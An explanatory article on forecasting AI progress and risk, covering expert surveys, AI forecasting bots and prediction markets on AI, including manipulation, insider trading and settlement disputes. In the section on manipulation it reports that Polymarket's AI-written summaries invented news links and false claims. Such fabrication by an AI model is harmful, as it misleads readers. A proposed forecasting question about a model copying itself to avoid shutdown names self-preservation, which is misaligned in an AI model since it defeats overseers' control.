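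Nobody could have known in 2025 that those people's forecasts deserved more weight. Giving more weight to everyone with high forecasts would have made the median for green technology even less accurate. A more modest remedy is to publish the whole range of answers. A minister may put the subject aside after reading only that the median is 20 per cent, but has reason to prepare if the results also show that a quarter of experts put the probability at 50 per cent or more.

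### Why they were too slow

Todd traces many of the misses, including Todd's own, to two habits. The first was to assume that test scores rise in a straight line. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, as does a rise from 10 to 20 per cent, so someone who sees a score go from 2 to 4 and then expects 10 to become 12 will be far too low. The second was to forecast a pace between the fast progress since 2024 and the slower trend before it, when the fast trend continued.

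A crowd with a different outlook showed that these mistakes were avoidable. At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey about the coming year, which the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, had advertised on X and in its newsletter. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior AI professionals. Half expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, above 10 per cent.

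| Question about the end of 2025 | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
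| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

(OpenAI's o3 model raised the first two levels to 24 and 71.7 per cent while people were still answering.)

The survey's forecasters were close to right on FrontierMath, even though in August 2025, with much more information, Todd expected only 32 per cent by the end of 2026. They underestimated revenue by about half, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure. But even with a corrected figure, their usual assumption of two- to threefold growth would have produced a forecast of only about $19 billion.

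The forecasters clearly overestimated only one thing, how much the public would worry about AI, perhaps because they worry about it themselves. They gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological and similar dangers to "high", which it did. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

This crowd was self-selected and far from representative. Familiarity with the subject seems to have mattered more than representativeness for predicting test scores a year ahead.

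Forecasts by company leaders are harder to weigh, because leaders gain from making AI sound powerful. Murphy and colleagues contrasted the panel with such leaders, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Todd finds that the leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Someone who took a forecast of six months to mean six to eighteen would have done quite well. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, also did well, and events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of its pace. Listeners who dismissed all these forecasts as hype were rejecting useful information along with the exaggeration. But Todd is a participant judging other participants, and chose which forecasts to compare. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

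### Who takes part, and who could cheat

FRI invites each participant, as the organisers of a deliberative poll do, so fake accounts are not much of a threat. Its choice of whom to invite matters more. About 42 per cent of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, so the headline figure, the median, was the 15th-lowest answer. If FRI had recruited ten more people who sincerely gave very low answers, the median would have dropped to the tenth-lowest of the original 29.

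One commenter thought that experts willing to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world are probably unusual in other ways. FRI did not claim that its experts were representative, but a newspaper reader who sees "experts say 3 per cent" won't know that.

Prizes can also distort forecasts. A Brier score rewards honesty on average, but a prize for the few best scores rewards luck. Suppose several hundred people compete on ten questions, everyone rightly thinks each event is 80 per cent likely, and only the top five are paid. An honest entrant can't score better than (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. An entrant who answers 100 per cent every time has a 0.8¹⁰ chance, or about 11 per cent, of a perfect score, and loses no money otherwise. The honest entrant's chance of a prize is closer to 1 per cent. Prizes for the top few encourage confident noise, unless organisers pay everyone in proportion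 to their score. Under either rule, someone who cares more about the published result than the prize has no reason to be honest, but using the median limits one person's influence on that result.

### AI forecasters

FRI has also run ForecastBench since 2024. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how FRI set the human standard that AI systems have to match. FRI gave each superforecaster and member of the public 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200, then combined their answers. Some questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from forecasting platforms and prediction markets.

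In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, writes sub-questions, searches for recent news, has several models forecast and uses another to combine their reasoning. On questions from forecasting platforms it ranked above the superforecasters' median, which no named system had done before. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, chance would produce a gap as large as the one measured about 41 per cent of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15 per cent.

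Good Judgment objected to FRI's comparison of superforecasters with newer systems in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters had last answered in July 2024, so FRI had to rely on a statistical extrapolation, which it says becomes less reliable with time. The superforecasters had also worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although teams consistently beat individuals in the original tournaments. Good Judgment also thought many of the questions were unlike those that governments and companies ask.

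It also suspected that the AI models were copying market prices. An earlier analysis by FRI had found a correlation of 0.994 between one model's forecasts and the market prices it had seen. A system that repeats the market's price will look as skilled as the market, but it adds no information, and averaging its forecasts with human ones would count the same opinion twice. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did no worse than the market but relied heavily on market prices, whereas superforecasters had beaten the market.

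Good Judgment sells superforecasters' judgments, so it would lose business if machines matched them. But its objections about teamwork and the old human scores are sound. FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, avoids some of these problems by having people and machines answer the same new questions at the same time, with the people's forecasts hidden from the machines. Between January and April 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of them. Metaculus compared the median forecast of the ten best bots with that of the Pros. Its score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two sides gave to what happened. The bots scored −1.25, which is not significantly different from zero, up from −20.03 in the second quarter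 of 2025. On yes-or-no questions alone, their score rose from −14.8 to −2.5, which means they went from giving the right answer about 14 per cent less probability than the Pros did to giving it about 2.5 per cent less.

The Pros kept a clearer lead as individuals. Nine of the ten beat every bot, and Cassi's bot finished 14th in the combined table. A review written before these results, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), had warned that most claims of parity came from questions that had already resolved, where a model may have seen the answer in its training data. The Metaculus questions were still open when the bots answered them. The bots ran mostly on 2025 models, and newer ones have since come out, so the gap may already have closed.

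The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, and combining two to ten bots improved the score to around −2. Adding more bots made it worse until the group reached about 50, after which it stayed roughly level. The bots added later were less skilled. Many bots also rely on the same few models and news searches, so a hundred bots provide much less information than a hundred independent forecasters.

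Metaculus runs 65 of its own bots on different models and gives them all the same instructions, which include the advice that good forecasters favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is sensible for questions about elections and interest rates. But the sceptics in FRI's 2023 project made the same assumption, and it seems to have led the superforecasters to underestimate how fast AI would progress.

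## Prediction markets on AI

Forecasting tournaments usually combine forecasts with a median, which can hide the forecasts of the few people who turn out to be right. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and anyone who thinks the crowd is wrong can bet more money on their view. One well-informed trader can therefore correct an error that everyone else shares, if they have enough money and expect to be paid.

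Monthly bets on prediction markets rose from $100 million at the start of 2024 to $13 billion by the end of 2025 (Kubinec, 2025, *Prediction markets*). Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, handle about 97 per cent of the trading (方, 2026, *美國預測市場雙雄 Kalshi、Polymarket 爭霸*). Manifold, a smaller site, uses play money. Most of the betting is not on public questions, and sport makes up about 90 per cent of Kalshi's volume (Asterisk, 2026).

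### How a price becomes a probability

The usual contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a contract that pays if an AI law passes costs 60 cents. Someone who thinks the law has a 70 per cent chance of passing expects an average profit of 10 cents from buying it. Someone who thinks the chance is 50 per cent can buy the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the law fails, for about 40 cents. Each purchase moves the price, and trading slows once few people still see a profit. Observers then read a price of 60 cents as a probability of 60 per cent.

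The price in a prediction market depends on how much each person stakes as well as on what they believe. In a simple model, it is the average belief weighted by money. If 90 traders with $10 each put the chance at 30 per cent, and ten traders with $1,000 each put it at 80 per cent, the price is about 76 cents, although nine traders in ten think the event unlikely. This weighting makes the price more accurate if the ten know more than the others. Traders who are often wrong lose money, so over many bets their beliefs count for less. But someone who made their money elsewhere can stake a large sum without any forecasting record.

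Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, which are lists of offers to buy or sell at stated prices. A trade happens when somebody accepts an offer. On an obscure question there may be no offers near the right price, leaving an informed person with nobody to trade with.

### Hanson's market maker

The economist Robin Hanson designed an automatic trading partner for such questions. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, starts from a rule that scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The market displays one current probability, and anyone may change it. Whoever does so receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. For a person who raises the probability from p to q, this gives

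loss if the event does not happen = b × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

gain if it does = b × ln(q / p)

The sponsor of the market chooses b, an amount of money that sets how hard the price is to move. With b = $1,000, a trader who pushes the price from 50 to 90 per cent pays 1,000 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about $1,609. The trader loses all of it if the event doesn't happen and makes a profit of about $588 if it does. If the true chance is 50 per cent, the trader's expected loss is (1,609 − 588)/2, or about $511.

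Whoever moves the price back to 50 can expect to gain the same $511. A manipulator therefore pays others to undo the manipulation and must pay again after each correction to keep the price at 90.

The sponsor pays to keep the market going. Since each trader takes over the previous trader's position, the sponsor's bill depends only on the first and last prices. A market that opens at 50 per cent costs its sponsor at most b × ln 2, or $693 here, however many people trade.

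The cost of moving a price on Polymarket or Kalshi depends on the offers standing at the time and how quickly other traders respond, so no formula like this applies.

### The AI questions people trade

Asterisk found several dozen markets on AI and about $25 million of trading on which company would have the top model on a given date. Other markets cover release dates, lawsuits, new laws and share offerings. The table gives examples from *Will OpenAI have the best AI model at the end of December*, a page on Struct, which tracks Polymarket, and from Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* The first three prices date from shortly before the June deadlines and the last from November.

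| Question (2026) | Price | Traded |
|---|---|---|
| Will Anthropic have the best AI model at the end of June? | 86% | $1.61 million |
| Will Anthropic release Claude 5 by 30 June? | 61% | $562,000 |
| Will OpenAI sell shares to the public by 30 June? | 1% | $574,000 |
| Will Anthropic be worth $1.5–1.75 trillion when it goes public? | 65.5% | $319,000 (all answers) |

Prices in markets on which company will have the best AI model have swung widely. Kubinec reports that when Kalshi opened a market in November 2024 on who would lead at the end of 2025, most traders expected OpenAI to. xAI's Grok reached 35 per cent for two weeks in March 2025, and Google's Gemini passed 91 per cent after the release of Gemini 3. In December 2025, Polymarket traders gave Google a 65 per cent chance of leading at the end of June 2026, but by that June they strongly favoured Anthropic. In October 2026 they gave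 Google 70 per cent for the end of that month, Anthropic 23 per cent, Meta 3.5 per cent and OpenAI less than 1 per cent, according to the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒.

"Best" in these markets means first on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. According to Struct's *Will Amazon have the best AI model at the end of December*, Polymarket's contract for the end of 2026 uses the Arena ranking at noon New York time on 31 December, with style control switched off, so long and heavily formatted answers keep their advantage. If models share first place, the higher unrounded score wins. Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* explains that if those scores are also equal, the company whose name comes first in the alphabet wins, so Google would beat xAI.

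Another market, for the end of January, settled on the ranking with style control on, according to Accrue's *Which company has the top AI model end of January?* The two settings can put different models first, so two markets on the "top" AI could pay out on different companies. Asterisk concludes that a firm choosing a supplier or an official writing a rule would learn little from these markets, because Arena measures voters' preferences and Kalshi's weekly contracts cover too short a period.

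### The 2024 election as a test

Most evidence on the accuracy of prediction markets comes from elections. Crane and Strumpf's *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) uses Brier scores, where lower is better, to evaluate daily forecasts of the American presidential race from 7 October to 5 November 2024.

| Forecaster | Type | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Market | 0.166 |
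| Betfair | Betting exchange | 0.176 |
| Bookmakers | Betting odds | 0.179 |
| Kalshi | Market | 0.185 |
| PredictIt (bets limited to $850 per contract) | Market | 0.219 |
| Silver Bulletin | Model based on polls | 0.241 |
| FiveThirtyEight | Model based on polls | 0.252 |
| The Economist | Model based on polls | 0.252 |

This is limited evidence that the markets forecast better than the polling models, because all 30 days of forecasts concerned one event. The markets gave Donald Trump a higher chance than the polling models did, and Trump won. Forecasting 60 per cent every day, without looking at any evidence, would have scored 0.16 and beaten them all. The seven closest states don't add seven independent tests either, since Trump won all of them.

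The study is more informative about who set the prices. Kalshi gave the researchers anonymous records of every trade. Its election traders were 86 per cent male, and half were under 30. If they had backed the candidate they liked, the price would probably have favoured Kamala Harris, because the money came from areas where only 28 per cent had voted Republican. People who traded once put 73 per cent of their money on Harris. But people with more than 100 trades supplied 93 per cent of the money, and which candidate they bet on was unrelated to the politics of their home area. An unrepresentative crowd can thus set an unbiased price if the people with the most money at stake care mainly about winning their bets.

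The markets did worse where little money was at stake. Kalshi's contracts on 24 seats in the House of Representatives opened six days before the vote and drew only $236,000 in total. Kalshi scored 0.241 on those seats and FiveThirtyEight's model scored 0.192 (lower is better). Six days of trading is too little to be sure why, but many AI questions attract even less money per contract.

Clinton and Huang (2025) are much more critical in *Prediction Markets?*, a Vanderbilt University study of more than 2,500 political markets over the last five weeks of the same campaign. They judged that 93 per cent of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78 per cent of Kalshi's and 67 per cent of Polymarket's. A Kalshi spokesman told DL News, in *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, that the study misunderstood prediction markets. He argued that the right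 test is calibration, or whether events priced at 20 per cent happen 20 per cent of the time, and that Kalshi is "almost perfectly accurate" by that measure.

Both measures have weaknesses. The share of correct markets depends on which questions a platform lists, since even perfect forecasters are often wrong about close races. On the one race that every platform covered, Crane and Strumpf's scores put Polymarket first among the markets and PredictIt last, the reverse of the Vanderbilt order. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing much. If 30 of 100 events happen, someone who gives each event a 30 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which 30 will happen.

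Joshua Clinton replied that accuracy was not the main point. Contracts on the same outcome had different prices on different platforms, and their daily price changes were largely unrelated. In 58 per cent of Polymarket's national presidential markets, a rise one day tended to be followed by a fall the next. If one platform sells a Trump contract for 60 cents and another sells the opposite contract for 37, a trader who buys both pays 97 cents and collects $1 whoever wins. These opportunities were most common in the last two weeks, even though the most money was then available to remove them. This may be partly because Polymarket was then offshore and many people could not easily use both platforms. But *Prediction Markets?* concludes that traders often react to the market's own movements as well as to political news.

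Saiegh's *Forecasting the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* found that the prices of options on American shares forecast the result better than polls or prediction markets did. This finding also rests on a single election.

### Markets on AI, science and disease

Nobody appears to have measured how accurate AI prediction markets are as a group. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) measured calibration by subject on Kalshi and Polymarket but has no category for AI. It puts launches of new technology under "Other", along with celebrity events and internet memes.

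In August 2026, Kalshi traders were betting on which company would lead the coding table of LiveBench, a set of test questions that its makers periodically rewrite, at the end of the year. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reports that an Anthropic contract cost nearly 60 cents, while the median forecast of an eight-member expert panel was 35 per cent for Anthropic and 36.7 per cent for OpenAI. The panel gave 9.5 per cent to companies on which Kalshi had no contract. If one of those companies wins, all nine Kalshi contracts pay nothing. The question settles on 31 December, but one result won't show which method is better.

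Across 6,797 markets on potentially useful subjects, Asterisk found that more trading went with better accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the total. Accuracy improved until early 2025 and then stopped improving. There were too few shared questions to compare these markets with Manifold or with unpaid forecasters on Metaculus. The writer used to work for Metaculus and now runs a company that supplies AI forecasters, so they have some interest in the result.

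Questions about disease are closer to AI risk, because they concern rare and frightening events. In 2021, a week before the Omicron variant arrived, a Kalshi market gave a 3 per cent chance that weekly COVID-19 cases in Germany would pass 35,000 by late December, and they did. Events given a 3 per cent chance should sometimes happen, but these weekly markets averaged only $8,000 of trading, so few people had a reason to study them. In May 2026, after an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship, Polymarket's price for a declared pandemic was 19 per cent. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reports that it had fallen to 5 per cent by the time of publication. A virologist quoted in the article called the chance of a global outbreak "very, very low", and an epidemiologist thought the bets mostly showed how the public felt. About $14 million had been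 traded, so a large volume doesn't ensure a sober price.

### Attempts to move the price

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) describes the largest direct test of manipulation. The researchers placed bets at random in 817 Manifold markets and recorded the prices every hour for 30 days and again after 60. By then, the bets still had a visible but smaller effect on prices. Prices recovered better in markets with more traders, more trading and an outside source of probabilities to compare with. Manifold's users play for reputation and, sometimes, for donations to charity, so traders with real money at stake might have corrected the prices faster.

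In an earlier laboratory experiment, reported in 2006, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter paid some traders in a market a bonus for high prices. The other traders knew this and became less willing to buy at the prices offered, and the final prices were as accurate as without the bonuses. Traders on a real platform, however, may not know that anyone is manipulating the price, or in which direction.

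The best-known suspected case of manipulation involved a French trader called Théo, who had about $42 million in bets on a Republican win across four Polymarket accounts in 2024. At one point Théo held more than 20 per cent of the contracts on a Trump victory. Crane and Strumpf found that Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 59.5 per cent that month, 2.4 points above Kalshi's, but did not try to estimate how much of the gap was due to Théo. Théo seems to have wanted profit, and made almost $50 million. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024) argues that the bets moved the price towards the truth, and that buying to create excitement is risky because the manipulator must later sell and push the price down again. That argument applies to people trying to make money from the market, but a company or campaign that wants a headline can treat the loss as an advertising cost.

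Trading volume, which readers often take as a sign of reliability, is easy to fake. In wash trading, someone buys from their own second account, perhaps to qualify for a platform's rewards, and risks almost nothing. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (2025), a Columbia University study, estimated that about a quarter of Polymarket's volume over three years came from wash trading.

Polymarket also publishes AI-written news summaries meant to explain why its prices moved. CJR's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) examined the 152 markets that had these summaries and at least $1 million at stake. It found 353 links to Associated Press stories that don't exist. One summary reported that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was running for president, though she had never announced a campaign.

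### Trading on inside knowledge

Employees of AI companies know when a model will be released and how it did on tests, so markets on AI are unusually open to insider trading. In December 2025 a group of users together won more than $10,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by the 13th, and other traders suspected a leak. Kubinec doubts there was one, because few people would risk a job at OpenAI for a few thousand dollars. But OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets, according to Asterisk.

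Traders have made much larger sums elsewhere. In May 2026 US authorities arrested a Google security engineer whom they accused of using unpublished search data to win more than $1 million on Polymarket, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026). Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reported that the engineer's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges. 商傳媒's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026) describes a special forces soldier accused of using knowledge of a military operation to win about $400,000. Kalshi now asks people in some sensitive markets to state where they work.

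Some supporters of prediction markets don't want to stop insider trading. *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's column on forecasting, argues that insider trades are bad for other traders but good for anyone who wants accurate information. This argument has some merit for AI risk. If engineers knew that their company was hiding a dangerous test result, their bets on a public incident could warn outsiders before any official report did.

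But the warning may come too late to help. Someone raised the price on the eventual winner of the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize from 4 to 73 per cent about twelve hours before the announcement. Insiders also drive away the traders who supply offers. Suppose a careful trader gains 2 cents per contract against ordinary opponents and loses 50 cents against an insider. That trader loses money overall once more than about one opponent in 26 is an insider, and will probably stop trading. The remaining market is accurate only just before leaks.

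Insiders can also change the outcome. People had been betting on which words would come up in a Coinbase earnings call, and at the end of the call chief executive Brian Armstrong read out a list of them, apparently as a joke. An employee of an AI company could delay a launch by a day to win a bet, and nobody outside the company would know why. Companies can avoid some of these problems by running private markets for staff. Google and Anthropic both have one, in which employees bet play money on questions such as when a team will finish a project.

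### Who decides what happened

Every contract needs someone to settle it. At Kalshi, a staff member reads the rules and decides. Polymarket uses a vote among owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA, in which voters on the losing side forfeit money to the winners. Each voter therefore wants to be in the majority, and the truth is usually the easiest answer for strangers to agree on. Owners also have a reason to vote honestly because UMA would lose value if nobody trusted the votes.

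Polymarket's system of settling markets by vote failed in March 2025. In a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States, voters had already decided that an apparent agreement in February didn't count. A group holding "yes" contracts requested a new vote when few people were watching and Polymarket's staff were away. With two minutes left, an employee announced that the answer should be "no", saw that it was too late to change the result, and switched to "yes", which won with 99 per cent of the vote.

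Someone can also tamper with the source used to settle a market. Polymarket had said it would settle a question about a small Ukrainian town using maps from the Institute for the Study of War. A few hours before the deadline, the map briefly and falsely showed Russian forces in control of the town, and the market paid out on "yes". The Institute said the change was unapproved and fired a staff member.

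Most disputes are honest disagreements over wording. Traders bet more than $100 million on whether President Zelensky would wear a suit, then argued over whether a particular jacket counted as one. The same problem affects AI questions. When Anthropic announced a model called Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, traders who had bet on the release of "Claude 5" had to check the contract's rules to know whether they had won. Contracts on whether a company has built human-level AI, or whether a model has "escaped", would be much harder to settle.

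Markets that settle on Chatbot Arena are also vulnerable to dishonest votes there. Someone who spent $100,000 on a company's contracts at 20 cents each would collect $500,000 if its model came first, which would pay for many votes. There is no known case of this, but the money gives people with no connection to any AI company a reason to try.

### Why prices reveal little about catastrophe

Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI kills everyone by 2100. If that happens, nobody will be left to pay or collect, so the contract is worth nothing even to a buyer who is certain of extinction. People who fear extinction have no reason to buy, so the price can't reflect their fear.

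Sceptics have little reason to trade either. Suppose the price is 20 cents and a sceptic is sure that the true chance is close to zero. The sceptic can buy the opposite contract for 80 cents and receive $1 in 74 years, a return of about 0.3 per cent a year. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, that $1 is worth less than 3 cents today, so the sceptic would do better with a savings account. The price could stay at 20 cents, or almost any other level, because no one has a financial reason to correct it.

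Shorter periods reduce this problem but don't remove it. Suppose a five-year contract on an AI disaster costs 15 cents and everyone thinks the chance is 2 per cent. The opposite contract costs 85 cents and will pay 98 cents on average, a return of about 3 per cent a year. If traders can earn 5 per cent elsewhere, the price will stay at 15 cents even though no one thinks the chance is that high.

Market prices can also understate the chance of a disaster that people survive, because money may be worth much less afterwards or the platform may no longer exist. If a dollar would then buy only a fifth of what it buys now, a contract that pays $1 if a disaster with a 10 per cent chance happens is worth about 2 cents.

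These problems are worse in small markets. Twenty-three people had traded only $812 in total on whether Amazon would have the best model at the end of 2026. Under Hanson's formula, exaggerating a small risk in such a market takes much less money than correcting it, and the correction is a poor investment. With b = $1,000, raising the price of a disaster from 1 to 10 per cent costs $95. Pushing it back to 1 per cent means staking $2,303 to win the same $95. If the true chance is 1 per cent, the person who makes the correction can expect to earn about $71, or 3 per cent of the stake, and may wait years for it.

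Regulators also limit what people can trade. Astral Codex Ten notes that American authorities disapprove of markets that might seem insensitive, such as bets on wars. Caution also makes practical sense, because a large contract on an AI attack would offer money to someone able to carry one out.

### Proposed remedies

Paying interest on stakes compensates traders for waiting. Kalshi pays about 3.25 to 4 per cent a year on cash and open positions, according to 方. In the five-year example above, 4 per cent interest would raise the sceptic's return from about 3 to more than 6 per cent a year, enough to make the correction worthwhile. But over 74 years, money that grows at 4 per cent a year ends up worth only about half as much as money that grows at 5 per cent. Interest also doesn't help buyers who expect to be dead by the time the market pays out.

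Two people can bet on whether AI will end the world if the one who doubts it pays in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. The person who fears disaster gets the money while it is still useful. If money can earn 2 per cent a year above inflation, the terms favoured Yudkowsky only if the chance of disaster was above about 35 per cent. This kind of bet is hard to turn into a public market because the doubter would have to trust a stranger to repay the money years later.

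A government or foundation could also make small markets harder to move by sponsoring one of Hanson's market makers. With b = $1 million, a trader would have to spend $95,000 to raise a disaster's price from 1 to 10 per cent, and should expect to lose about $71,000 of that if the true chance is 1 per cent. If the market also opens at 1 per cent, the sponsor should expect to lose at most about $56,000. The sponsor would lose the most, about $4.6 million, if the disaster happened after traders had become sure of it.

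Organisers can also replace a distant question with ones that settle soon, such as whether a testing organisation will find by 2030 that a model can copy itself and avoid being shut down. Traders can expect to be alive to collect their winnings, and those with a good record can build up money to stake on later questions. But the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project found that even a good question of this kind would barely narrow the gap between sceptics and worried forecasters. Linking the prices on these questions to the risk of catastrophe takes a further argument, and the two sides disagree about that argument.

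Conditional markets are meant to estimate the effect of a decision. Traders might bet in one market on the chance of an AI disaster if governments pause training, and in another on the chance if they don't, with all bets cancelled in the market whose condition isn't met. But governments are more likely to pause after a frightening accident, so traders would expect a higher chance of disaster with a pause, even if pausing made people safer.

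Astral Codex Ten suggests a second set of markets, in which people bet on what the conditional prices will be on the day before the decision. By then everyone will know whether an accident has happened, so both prices will take it into account. In the column's example, traders estimate two parties' effects on economic growth when oil might be discovered. The ordinary conditional markets put the difference between the parties at 1.4 percentage points, while the second set gave the true figure of 3. The method still fails if the decision-makers know something that traders don't, as a government with secret reports about an AI system might.
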